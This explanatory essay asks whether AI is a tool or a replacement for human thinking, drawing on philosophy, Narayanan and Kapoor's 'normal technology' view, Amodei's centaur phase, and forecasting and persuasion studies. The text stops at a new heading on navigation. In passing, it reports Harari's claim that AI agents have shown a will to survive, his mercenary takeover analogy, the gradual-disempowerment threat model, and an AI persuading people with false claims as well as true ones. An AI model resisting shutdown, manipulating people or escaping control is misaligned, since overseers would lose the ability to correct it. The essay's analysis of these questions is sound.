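# Is AI a Tool, and When Does a Tool Replace Human Thinking?

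## What the words "tool", "agent" and "replacement" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a letter, reading an X-ray or writing a computer program. Many people call it a tool, like the calculator or the word processor, and expect people to keep deciding what it is for, however capable it becomes. Others think AI is a tool only for now and will eventually do the thinking without people. The two sides expect people to hand over different tasks, lose different skills and have different work left to do. Loose vocabulary makes the disagreement worse, because two people who use the word "tool" differently can agree on every fact about a chatbot and still argue about whether it is one.

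### What "just a tool" claims

The everyday sentence "AI is just a tool" combines three claims: AI has no aims of its own, its users are responsible for what it does, and it preserves or expands their abilities. All three are more or less true of a hammer, which makes the comparison appealing. But some of these claims can be true when others are false. A dog has aims of its own, yet its owner is still responsible if it bites someone. A car has no aims and its driver is responsible for a crash, but someone who drives everywhere may become less fit.

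So evidence for one claim provides little support for the others. Whether AI has aims is a question about the system itself. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots, have beliefs, desires and intentions. They examine whether the models represent the world internally and whether they have dispositions to act, and they argue that the models meet key requirements of several philosophical theories of representation. Representing the world is very different from wanting something, but people who say "just a tool" usually assume there is nothing to investigate. Responsibility is partly decided by courts and legislatures. Effects on people's abilities have to be measured one skill at a time.

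Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, argues that AI is a tool and not an agent, but quotes the philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev's view that a machine can be a great tool only for a person who is "a free spirit". Under that condition, whether AI is a great tool depends on the user as well as the machine.

### Where a chatbot stops being a tool

Jon Dron, who studies learning and technology at Athabasca University in Canada, lists five attributes of a tool in *Just a metatool?*. By his account, a tool is an object (physical, digital or conceptual), it has a purpose, it can extend an intelligent actor's capabilities, the actor performs an organised action with it, and that action changes something other than the tool. A pebble is a tool when someone sharpens a knife with it, but not when it sits in a block of concrete, because nobody is doing anything with it there.

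The table applies the list to a chatbot and a software agent. A software agent is a program that takes an instruction and carries out many steps by itself, such as opening web pages or running other programs.

| Dron's attribute | A chatbot that writes a letter | A software agent that books a trip |
|---|---|---|
| An object | Yes, a digital one | Yes, a digital one |
| With a purpose | Yes | Yes |
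| Extends what a person can do | Yes, while the person has it | Yes, while the person has it |
| The person performs an organised action with it | In part: the person writes the request and the chatbot composes the letter | Barely: the person names the destination, and the agent searches, compares and pays |
| The action changes something else | Yes, a text | Yes, a bank balance and an airline's records |

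The fourth row is the only difficult one. Dron uses washing up as a comparison. A sponge is a tool, but a dishwasher is an appliance, because once someone has loaded it, the machine does all the washing. Dron classes generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, with the dishwasher, though it has some oddities. No human designed the particular work it does, nobody can properly inspect that work, and it uses tools itself, including programming languages and web crawlers. For Dron, the tool is the prompt, the typed request, because that is what the person handles. Dron also compares the AI to a sheepdog: the shepherd's tools are the commands and the treats, not the dog. The proposed name for AI of this kind is "metatool", a thing that uses tools to do people's bidding.

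Dron accepts that AI has no aims of its own and that generative AIs act on their users' intentions. Dron still rejects the word "tool", because people who think of AI that way imagine that they are amplifying their own thinking, "when what we are actually doing is using theirs [the AIs']".

The line between a tool and an appliance is less clear than the sponge and the dishwasher suggest. Dron admits this about the vacuum cleaner, whose motor provides the suction while a person steers the hose. A chatbot can also be either one, depending on how it is used. A writer who asks for six synonyms and picks one is using it as a tool, while a writer who asks for the whole essay is using it as an appliance. A commenter under Dron's post makes a similar point with working dogs. An airport sniffer dog checks the item its handler points to, while a dog that searches a wilderness for a lost walker follows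 its own nose.

A simpler pair of definitions is more useful for comparing cases. A tool is something a person uses to reach a goal they have chosen. An agent is a system that chooses its own steps toward a goal and acts on them, and in a stronger sense an agent also chooses the goal. ("Tool AI", a term from AI safety research, is narrower and refers to proposals for how to build AI systems.) On these definitions, the trip-booking program is both. It is the traveller's tool because the traveller chose the trip, and it is an agent in the weaker sense because it chose the steps for booking it. The traveller's use of the program is an example of delegation, which means handing over a whole task, including the choice of how to do it.

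Under these definitions, a tool can also serve someone other than the person using it. Dron says of Amazon's search box, "If it is anyone's tool, it is Amazon's", because it puts what the company wants to sell ahead of what the shopper searched for.

### Whose agency is in question

In *An Agent or a Tool?*, an essay in the journal *Contemporary Aesthetics*, David Holtgrave (2025) suggests, roughly, that calling AI an agent may reveal more about the speaker than about the machine. Philosophers usually tie agency to intentionality (roughly, acting with a purpose in mind), autonomy and responsibility. Holtgrave thinks it would be wild to credit current AI with full human agency, but grants that somebody could define a weaker kind that AI has. He asks what calling the AI an agent adds when a person is also involved. If a description with the person as the only agent explains the event equally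 well, it adds nothing to the explanation.

Holtgrave gives the example of a painter who buys a robot. At first the robot often botches complicated orders, but with practice the painter learns which commands produce which results and can handle the robot as surely as a brush. A bystander who sees the robot at work will say that a machine made the picture. The painter, who knows how every stroke came about, will disagree, and any flaw in the canvas will be the painter's mistake. Holtgrave concludes that the robot looked like an agent only to somebody who did not know how to use it. Similarly, a person who burns their hair with a toaster has not learned that the toaster wanted anything. On this view, it is better to replace questions about AI's agency with questions about what people can and should do with AI.

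Holtgrave answers two objections. The first is that AI systems are black boxes, meaning that nobody can easily follow their inner workings. Holtgrave replies that a photographer doesn't need to understand the physics of a camera to know what it will do. The second is that AI gives varying answers to the same input. Holtgrave replies that people who throw dice intend the result to be decided by chance, and nobody credits the dice with the result.

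This argument works well as long as practice lets the user foresee the result. It works less well the more the machine does on its own, as Holtgrave's own example of a labourer on a building site shows. The labourer is in one sense part of the site's equipment, but is plainly also an agent. If the construction fails, nobody says that the management hadn't learned to operate the labourer properly. A program that takes hundreds of steps its user never sees is somewhere between the robot and the labourer, and the more of these steps it takes, the more it resembles the labourer. The argument also doesn't address the user's own abilities, since a painter who has mastered the robot is the sole author of the picture but may be unable to draw a hand ten years later.

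L. M. Sacasas, who writes the newsletter The Convivial Society, thinks that all of the change is of this last kind. In *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (June 2026), he criticized "just a tool" talk in general and wrote that AI "is an environment, and you are in it". An environment affects the people inside it, however careful they are. Sacasas draws on the social critic Ivan Illich, who came to believe that an age of systems had replaced the age of tools around the middle of the twentieth century. On this view, nobody can step outside a system the way a person can put down a tool. As a remedy, Sacasas proposes a kind of ascetic training of perception, whereas others would teach people to use AI wisely.

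Sacasas cites the last two decades of smartphones and social media as evidence, along with a few reports from acquaintances and readers. One reader at a company of 600,000 people wrote that the teams using AI most carefully were the ones losing the ability to tell a good option from a safe one. As Sacasas acknowledges, this is anecdotal. Testing it would require comparing careful users, careless users and people who abstain. Readers of The Convivial Society raised a more serious objection, that if AI deforms even disciplined users, it is hard to see how disciplined perception could help. Another reader planned to keep saying "tool" because the word weakens the idea that a chatbot is a friend.

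Something may be both an environment and a tool. A road network is an environment, and people still use it to reach places they have chosen, though the roads strongly influence those choices. Sacasas casts doubt on the claim that AI leaves its users' abilities unchanged.

### Enhancement, replacement, displacement

A scheme from cognitive science makes that claim easier to examine. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), Olivia Guest of Radboud University focuses on how a machine relates to a person's thinking rather than on what the machine is. Guest counts as AI any relationship in which an artefact appears to do some part of human cognitive labour, a definition broad enough to include alarm clocks. Such relationships involve cognitive offloading, the use of something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task requires.

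Guest then sorts the relationships into three types, which can overlap. Enhancement benefits the person, typically by teaching a new skill. Replacement is neutral and leaves existing skill unchanged. Displacement is harmful. It leads to deskilling, where people lose a skill or never learn it because a machine does the work, and it tends to hide the labour of other people who keep the machine running.

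Arithmetic supplies an example of each. An abacus is enhancement because it does nothing without someone who can work the beads, and learning to work them improves mental arithmetic. An electronic calculator does the adding itself, and its user only needs to read numbers and press buttons. For an adult who can already add, Guest labels it replacement in a table but calls the same relationship "likely enhancement" in the text, because the adult saves time and loses almost nothing. Guest concedes that people may lose the ability to do long division, and that they accept this. The electronic computer is displacement. Before it, "computer" was a job, often held by a woman. Katherine Johnson calculated spacecraft trajectories at NASA, and when the agency turned to machines, staff asked her to check the machines' figures. The occupation later disappeared, and for a long time historians left out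 the women who had practised it. Johnson presumably still knew how to calculate, so "displacement" in this scheme covers both the loss of a job and the loss of a skill, which are worth distinguishing.

A child who knows the numerals and the plus sign but has not yet learned to add can press the same keys on the adult's calculator and read off the same correct total. The child then skips the practice that teaches addition, and Guest classes this as mostly displacement. The calculator is the same in both cases, but the users differ in what they could do beforehand and in whether the calculator does work that they have already learned from or were about to learn from.

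*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculator use improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. This is evidence against a general rule that calculators harm learners. The findings and Guest's example can both be true, because pupils in a classroom get lessons along with the calculator, while Guest's imagined child uses it to avoid learning.

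Guest labels all of today's generative systems displacement, whether they write essays, make pictures or keep people company. This seems inconsistent with Guest's treatment of the calculator. If the label depends on the person, a novelist and a twelve-year-old who ask a chatbot for an essay should not automatically get the same one. Guest treats chatbots more harshly because a sum has one right answer that anyone can verify, whereas a chatbot's user can rarely be sure that the output is what they wanted. This is a good reason for experts to be careful, but it does not by itself show that they lose anything.

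### When the tool might be part of the mind

All of this assumes a boundary between the person and the artefact. In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that this boundary need not be the skull. Their best-known example has two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her.

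The example rests on what philosophers call the parity principle. If part of the world does a job that everyone would count as thinking if it were done in the head, then that part of the world is part of the thinking. The video game Tetris gives a more ordinary example. Players have to judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Turning the shape in the mind takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen takes about 100, plus 200 to select the button. Players therefore often rotate the piece to find out whether it fits, so pressing the button does part of the work they would otherwise do in their heads.

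Clark and Chalmers did not think every handy object counts as part of the mind. Otto's notebook does because he constantly has it with him, can easily get information from it, and automatically trusts what he reads there. Otto also consciously endorsed each entry when he wrote it down, but they consider it arguable whether this fourth feature is necessary. In 1998, they thought the internet would probably fail on several counts for anyone who wasn't unusually dependent on it and trusting of it.

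The thesis affects what counts as losing an ability. Capability is what a person can do with the tool, and competence is what the person can still do without it. Otto's capability is fine, but his competence is poor. If the notebook is part of his mind, though, testing him without it is a bit like testing Inga with part of her brain switched off, and the worry about lost competence starts to look like an unjustified preference for abilities located inside the head. Clark and Chalmers do not go that far. They allow that the abilities people carry everywhere are of interest in their own right. According to New Scientist, Clark also worries that people who extend their minds into online AI are exposed if the service becomes unavailable, and that "offloading begets offloading". Reliance is the share of a task that a person habitually passes to the tool, and researchers can model mathematically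 how reliance and competence affect each other.

In 2025 Clark applied the extended mind thesis to generative AI. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), a paper on compulsive information-seeking with AI, he argues that such systems can in principle become extended parts of a person's cognition if people practise "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that keep external thinking from degrading internal thinking. Smart, Clowes and Clark also apply the thesis to language models in *ChatGPT, extended* (2025). According to Margondai and colleagues, the paper finds a similarity between the extended mind and models that retrieve stored documents to help them answer.

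Otto does not fact-check his notebook, but a sensible user does check a language model, because its false statements can sound very confident. Margondai and colleagues conclude that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". The more carefully a person vets the model's answers, as cognitive hygiene requires, the less the model resembles Otto's notebook, so the person who best fits the 1998 conditions is one who believes everything the model prints.

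The main objection, which is older and more general, is that a thing can interact closely and reliably with a mind without being part of it, just as the neurons that make a muscle contract are not part of the muscle. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, call the mistake of overlooking this the coupling-constitution fallacy. They open with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. To show that a notebook thinks, or is part of a thinker, one would have to say what makes any process cognitive. They propose that cognition involves content that does not get its meaning from convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it should, whereas what a set of neurons means does not depend on any such agreement. They admit that psychology has no settled theory of what cognition is. Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution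 and the Cognitive Kind*, replied that much of the dispute was a misunderstanding and that the objection fails to undermine the case for extended minds.

Part of Adams and Aizawa's evidence is out of date. They pointed out that phones, cameras and DVD players, unlike brains, cannot process language or recognise faces across varied conditions, and software now does both. This does little to support Clark's view. A notebook is a plausible part of Otto because so little happens inside it, whereas a system that composes an argument by itself looks more like a second thinker. This is close to Dron's point about using the machine's abilities in place of one's own. Clark and Chalmers would not be greatly troubled, since they allowed that a spouse or a secretary could hold some of a person's beliefs, but a person does not learn something just because their secretary knows it.

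Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, go further than Clark and argue that AI, once a tool and then a social partner, should now count as part of the user's self. Yet they too distinguish what the person does from what the AI does. They worry about "unstructured delegation", in which the AI takes over judging and evaluating without anyone having decided what the person will still do. We can therefore ask what is left for the person to do without settling where the mind ends.

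### Three tests of replacement

In ordinary speech, a machine has replaced a person when it does what the person used to do. Guest uses "replacement" only for the harmless kind, which is too narrow to cover this everyday sense, but the everyday sense is too vague to decide particular cases. Three tests make it more exact: whether the person keeps the skill without the tool, whether the person and the tool together get a better result than the machine alone, and who sets the goal. Responsibility is not one of the tests because a person can be responsible for work a machine did, as the owner of a dishwasher is for the plates it breaks.

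A bookkeeper who totals a column of figures on a calculator can still add by hand, only more slowly, so the calculator has not replaced the skill. It has completely replaced the bookkeeper in producing the result, because the bookkeeper cannot make the total more correct, and redoing it by hand is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one. The bookkeeper still sets the goal by deciding which figures to add and what the sum is for. People can therefore call the calculator a tool because the bookkeeper sets the goal, or a replacement for human adders because of the total it produces.

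The Amazon search that Dron describes is a different case. A shopper can still judge a kettle without help, and does better by scrolling past the first results than by accepting them. But the shopper wants the best kettle for the money, and the company ranked the results with a different goal.

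## The two views and what each predicts

The tool view holds that AI will remain something people use and control, and the transition view holds that this is a stage that will end. Two of the tool view's predictions are specific enough to check against recent evidence.

### AI as a normal technology

The fullest statement of the tool view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor. They present this view as a description of current AI, a prediction of the most likely future and a recommendation, and a reader can accept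 the recommendation while doubting the prediction.

They argue first that methods such as large language models can improve very quickly, but that turning a method into a useful product takes longer. People and organisations take longer still to adopt the product and rearrange their work around it. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity did little for factory productivity. Owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their factories around the production line, which also changed how they hired and trained workers.

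Progress is even slower when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because their developers couldn't let them crash millions of times. In hospitals, a sepsis-prediction tool from the software company Epic missed two thirds of cases after doing well in internal tests. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis.

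Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The survey is now more than two years old, so it is weak evidence of how much people use AI today.

Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument is that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence. People today have much the same brains and bodies as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools give them far more power. AI is another such tool, so an AI system should be compared with a person using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than that person. They make an exception for tasks that depend on speed, such as chess, where a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think few real-world tasks are like this.

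Someone who only copies an AI's answer does exactly as well as the AI, so comparing people who use AI with AI alone is too easy on the people. A stricter test is whether the person still improves on what the AI does alone. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, chess players no longer do.

Third, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of people's jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling how it does it. Before the Industrial Revolution most jobs were manual labour, whereas factory workers today spend much of their time monitoring, programming and fixing machines. They prefer to control AI through periodic audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something looks wrong, automatic circuit breakers and strict limits on what a system can access. They think that requiring a person to approve every action would waste most of the benefit of automation, so the person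 would become a rubber stamp or lose out to a less careful competitor. They expect market forces to keep people in these roles, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business.

### The crane operator

Narayanan updated the argument in July 2026 in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul. He compared knowledge workers to crane operators. The crane does the heavy lifting and the operator stays in control, so the job becomes operating and understanding the machine. His main example is software engineers, who still decide what to build and are responsible for what they deliver, while AI writes more of the code.

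He also pointed to jobs that have survived predictions that they would disappear. Ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be basically extinct within five years, but there are now more of them. Machine translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable.

Nobody minds that a crane operator can't lift a steel beam by hand. But if AI is a crane for thinking, its users may also become unable to do the thinking without it. Narayanan himself worries about this. He describes a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and lose what little skill they had, and he recommends learning a task before using AI for it.

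A crane is built so that it does nothing without an operator, but an AI agent can keep choosing steps and acting on them after its user leaves. The agent needs a person only while that person improves the result or somebody insists on having a person there.

Narayanan partly acknowledges this. He describes a race between people who use AI and AI systems acting alone, and he thinks people can win it and reach what he calls "co-superintelligence". This is weaker than the 2025 essay's claim that AI could not in any useful sense be more intelligent than people using AI, which would mean that people could not lose such a race. He says that winning will take policy and politics, and that a world in which AI systems own and run companies would be dystopian even if the systems were well behaved.

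He also makes an exception to the framework for some future discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Even then, he doubts that a laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work, because unreliable systems, regulation and undocumented professional knowledge would still slow adoption. The exception is reasonable, but it makes the long-run version of the tool view harder to test. If AI did start to do everything without people, a defender could say that a discontinuity had occurred and that the framework never covered it.

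Margaryan defends the tool view on different grounds in her "human-at-the-helm" thesis. She rejects two other ways of thinking about AI, as a competitor and as a collaborator. She argues that agents act with forethought and intention, monitor themselves and reflect on what they do, which machines currently don't. In her view, describing humans and AI as "collaborating" therefore gives the machine a status it doesn't have. She also warns that people who treat AI as a tool can still become dependent on it.

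Margaryan's argument is about what AI is and who should be in charge of it. No benchmark score would refute it, since a system could outperform every human forecaster without having intentions. The argument is also little help in predicting how much work people will hand over, because a company can delegate its accounts to a system that has no intentions.

### The transition view

The idea that people and computers will be partners only for a while is almost as old as AI research. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a partnership in which people would set goals, form hypotheses and evaluate results, while computers did the routine work. He thought machines might eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions, but that for a fairly long time before then, people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together.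 He suggested that the partnership would be in use for about 15 years, but added that it might be 10 or 500.

In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that software engineering was in its "centaur phase", a period in which a person and a machine together outperform either alone. The name comes from chess, where a person working with a computer could once beat any computer playing alone. Amodei thinks this interim may be "very brief" in software, perhaps only a few years, according to Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* (2026).

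Infobae's *La "fase centauro"* (2026) sets out the argument's three stages. First, AI does part of the work and a person supervises. Then AI does all of the work, still under supervision. Finally, the supervision becomes unnecessary. Amodei added that demand for software engineers might rise during the centaur phase. Rising employment is one of Narayanan's main arguments for the tool view, but if both views predict more jobs at first, the growth in radiology doesn't show which is right.

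Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei expects AI to displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years, because human-level systems will take time to spread through society. Early in 2025 he predicted that AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months, and Fortune judged this largely true at Anthropic. Adoption is likely to be fastest at a company that builds AI, so this is better evidence about the methods than about the wider economy. Amodei also sells the systems he makes predictions about, though that work gives him an early view of what they can do.

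The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a more general argument in a January 2026 Davos speech, which appears in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He said that a knife is a tool because its owner decides whether to cut salad or murder someone with it, while AI is a knife that can make that decision itself. He told the partly legendary story of Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it over. Harari thinks leaders understand this danger with human mercenaries but overlook it when they bring in AI.

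Harari's knife is an agent in the stronger sense because it chooses its own goal, while the AI agents that companies sell mostly choose only the steps. Harari says AI agents have shown that they can acquire a will to survive, but his argument about delegation doesn't depend on this. After the speech, the neuroscientist Irene Tracey suggested that people might still value human thinkers, as they value Olympic runners even though cars are faster. Harari asked whether she would follow a human financial adviser with a life story or an AI with no emotions that gave better advice. People who always choose the better advice will hand over their decisions to a machine, even if it has no desires of its own.

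Tracey also asked how universities could keep people thinking when students already rely too heavily on ChatGPT. Harari replied that people think better than AI for now and should tell students so, but that they also need to prepare for a time when this is no longer true. He imagined AI designing a financial system that no human could understand. People would be like horses, which can see themselves being sold for gold coins but don't know what money is.

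*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any machine seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, and people will have less leverage to object. This can happen even if each company or ministry has sensible reasons for replacing its staff. Losses in one area also make losses in another harder to resist, for instance when wealth from automated firms influences legislation.

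### Where the arguments part

The transition view's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. AI systems will keep getting better at cognitive work and will not stop at the human level.
2. For most such work, there will come a point at which a person no longer improves on what AI does alone.
3. Competition will then push people and organisations to delegate whole tasks, including the supervision.
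4. People who neither do the work nor understand it will lose their skills and, eventually, their real say over its goals.

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly accept that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they reject the idea that people will stop improving the result. They think people using AI will stay ahead in most fields, and that in some fields nobody can get much better because the remaining errors come from chance. They also deny that competition favours handing over supervision, because they expect poorly controlled systems to do badly in the market. Margaryan rejects the final step for a different reason. She holds that only people have purposes, so a machine cannot take over setting goals.

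Amodei and Kulveit's group can accept most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about slow adoption, but they reject the premise that specifying and checking will remain human work. If AI learns to write a program, it may also learn to test it and to ask the customer what the program should do. Slow adoption would then delay the end of the tool stage but not prevent it.

The disagreement about competition is the hardest to settle by argument. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a firm whose staff approve every AI decision may lose to a less careful one, but they expect audits and automatic safeguards to be cheap enough to survive competition. Their best example is self-driving cars, where they think Waymo's safety record helped it beat more aggressive rivals. But customers and regulators are more likely to notice a car crash than a manager who has stopped reading AI-written reports.

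The table lists what each view implies for delegation, skills and jobs. Some entries are inferences from each side's arguments, because neither has published a complete list of predictions.

| | Tool view | Transition view | Evidence against the tool view | Evidence against the transition view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | People hand over more of the steps but still decide what they want and control the result. The change takes decades. | People hand over whole tasks and later the supervision too, within a few years in software. | Organisations that drop human supervision get better results than those that keep it. | AI keeps improving for many years, and organisations that keep human supervision still get better results. |
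| Skill loss | Technical skills matter less and judgement matters more. People who learn a task before using AI can keep their skill. | People lose judgement as well, because they no longer do or understand the work. | Experienced supervisors become worse at catching the machine's errors. | People who supervise AI every day stay good at catching its errors without help. |
| Human roles | More jobs involve specifying, evaluating and controlling AI. | Demand for people may rise briefly, then falls, starting with entry-level work. | AI takes over specification and evaluation, and these jobs shrink. | These jobs keep growing long after AI can do the rest of the work. |

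Most of this evidence will take years to collect, but Narayanan and Kapoor also made two narrower predictions in 2025. They wrote that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their self-interest. In both cases, they thought trained people were already close to the limit of what is possible.

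### Forecasting: about level

The strongest human competitors are superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of putting accurate probabilities on future events. The most recent comparison is *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), from the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of ten professional human forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap so small that it could easily be due to chance. The human team had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

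The individual results were a little better for the humans. When Wilson ranked every bot and professional separately, humans took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

In other contests, AI has matched or slightly outperformed human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, combines several language models and searches for up-to-date information before forecasting. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, but the institute said the overall results suggested parity rather than a clear AI lead.

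In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The cup had hundreds of entrants, so a single victory involves some luck, but the trend is harder to dismiss. Robert de Neufville, a writer on forecasting, had argued a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he wrote that they were now close. He works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters.

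The main objection to the ForecastBench result is that the human forecasts are old. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has used statistics to extend the comparison since then. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment complained that improving AI systems were being compared with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment works with superforecasters and has an interest in the outcome, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus results don't have this problem because the professionals and the bots competed in the same season.

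Dominus (2026) raised a different problem with the market questions, which give forecasters the current market price. By August, no forecaster, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. A high score on these questions may therefore show mainly that a forecaster knew when to use the market price as the forecast.

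People probably also still lead at some kinds of forecast, such as conditional questions. One example is how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Governments and companies need answers like this when they choose between policies. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cites experts who thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, although they expected it to improve gradually.

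So the forecasting prediction has narrowly survived, because AI has caught up with trained people without clearly passing them. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation also implies this result, since if the remaining errors come mostly from chance, AI should reach the human level and then improve little. But the results would look the same now if AI were still improving and about to pass them. A few more seasons should show which is happening, provided that the contests include enough geopolitical questions. ForecastBench doesn't match the prediction exactly, because it also covers economic and financial data.

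The results also don't show whether a superforecaster with a good bot would beat the same bot alone. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment argues for combining superforecasters with AI. If the combination consistently beats the bot alone, forecasting is in a centaur phase. Both views allow for such a phase, but the tool view also requires it to last.

### Persuasion: ahead, but not on the exact question

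The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to the tool view. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people as the audience. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

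Ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points relative to the control group. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems moved them by about 13. The debaters had chosen the topics themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. Many of them then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Their average rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance and still left them well behind the AI.

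The AI's advantage came mainly from speed and volume. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced nearly 300 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Under these limits it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

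This result challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that speed gives machines a decisive advantage in chess but doesn't matter in most areas. They had named persuasion as an area where people were already near the limit, but speed mattered a great deal in text conversations. They could reply that the tie at human speed shows the AI's arguments were more numerous but no better. That is a fair point about the AI's skill, but a political campaign has no reason to slow its chatbot down.

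Participants had nothing to lose in these conversations, so the conversations don't test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. The fourth experiment comes closer because it used real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the human persuaders increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

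This still isn't a real test of the self-interest prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected similar evidence from an earlier study, in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. Someone who gives 21 pence to a children's charity may also be happy with the decision, and the stakes are much lower than in the £20 study.

A better test would ask people to do something they had no good reason to do. For example, researchers could let participants keep either £5 or £2, then have an AI or a trained person argue for the £2. Experiments with larger losses would soon become unethical, so researchers may never run a controlled test of the most worrying version of the prediction, in which AI talks people into something dangerous.

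When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. All the conversations were in text between strangers, and a friend or a family doctor might be more persuasive than either the AI or a human stranger.

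The experiments didn't test people who persuade with AI's help, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor think matters most. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text. A canvasser who could paste in the AI's replies could probably match the AI, but the AI would then be doing the persuading. To support the tool view, the canvasser would have to improve on those replies, for instance by noticing when a donor had heard enough.

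The self-interest prediction therefore remains untested, but the reason behind it looks weaker. If trained people were close to the limit of persuasion, an AI should not have been able to move opinions 50% further than champion debaters did. Narayanan and Kapoor underestimated AI in ordinary persuasion, but they could still be right that people resist more strongly when their own money or safety is at stake.

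In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan repeated the general argument that many tasks have inherent limits and that people have nearly reached them. His example was the weather, which can't be predicted precisely a year ahead because it is chaotic. He did not discuss the persuasion results or the forecasting contests.

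## Maps and satellite navigation: a model of how a tool builds or erodes a skill

A visitor to an unfamiliar city can find a museum with a paper map or with a satellite navigation app. Both are tools, because the visitor chose the museum, but they leave the visitor with different amounts of work. A map reader has to work out where they are, choose a route and match the streets to the drawing. The app finds the position, plans the route and announces each turn. (People usually call it GPS, after the Global Positioning System of satellites.)

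The tool view and the transition view both expect people to lose some skills to AI, but neither explains in detail why people learn from one tool and get worse by using another. Navigation is a good place to look for an explanation because researchers were studying it long before ChatGPT, and they can test the skill by taking the aid away and seeing whether the person gets lost.

### Short walks with a map or a phone

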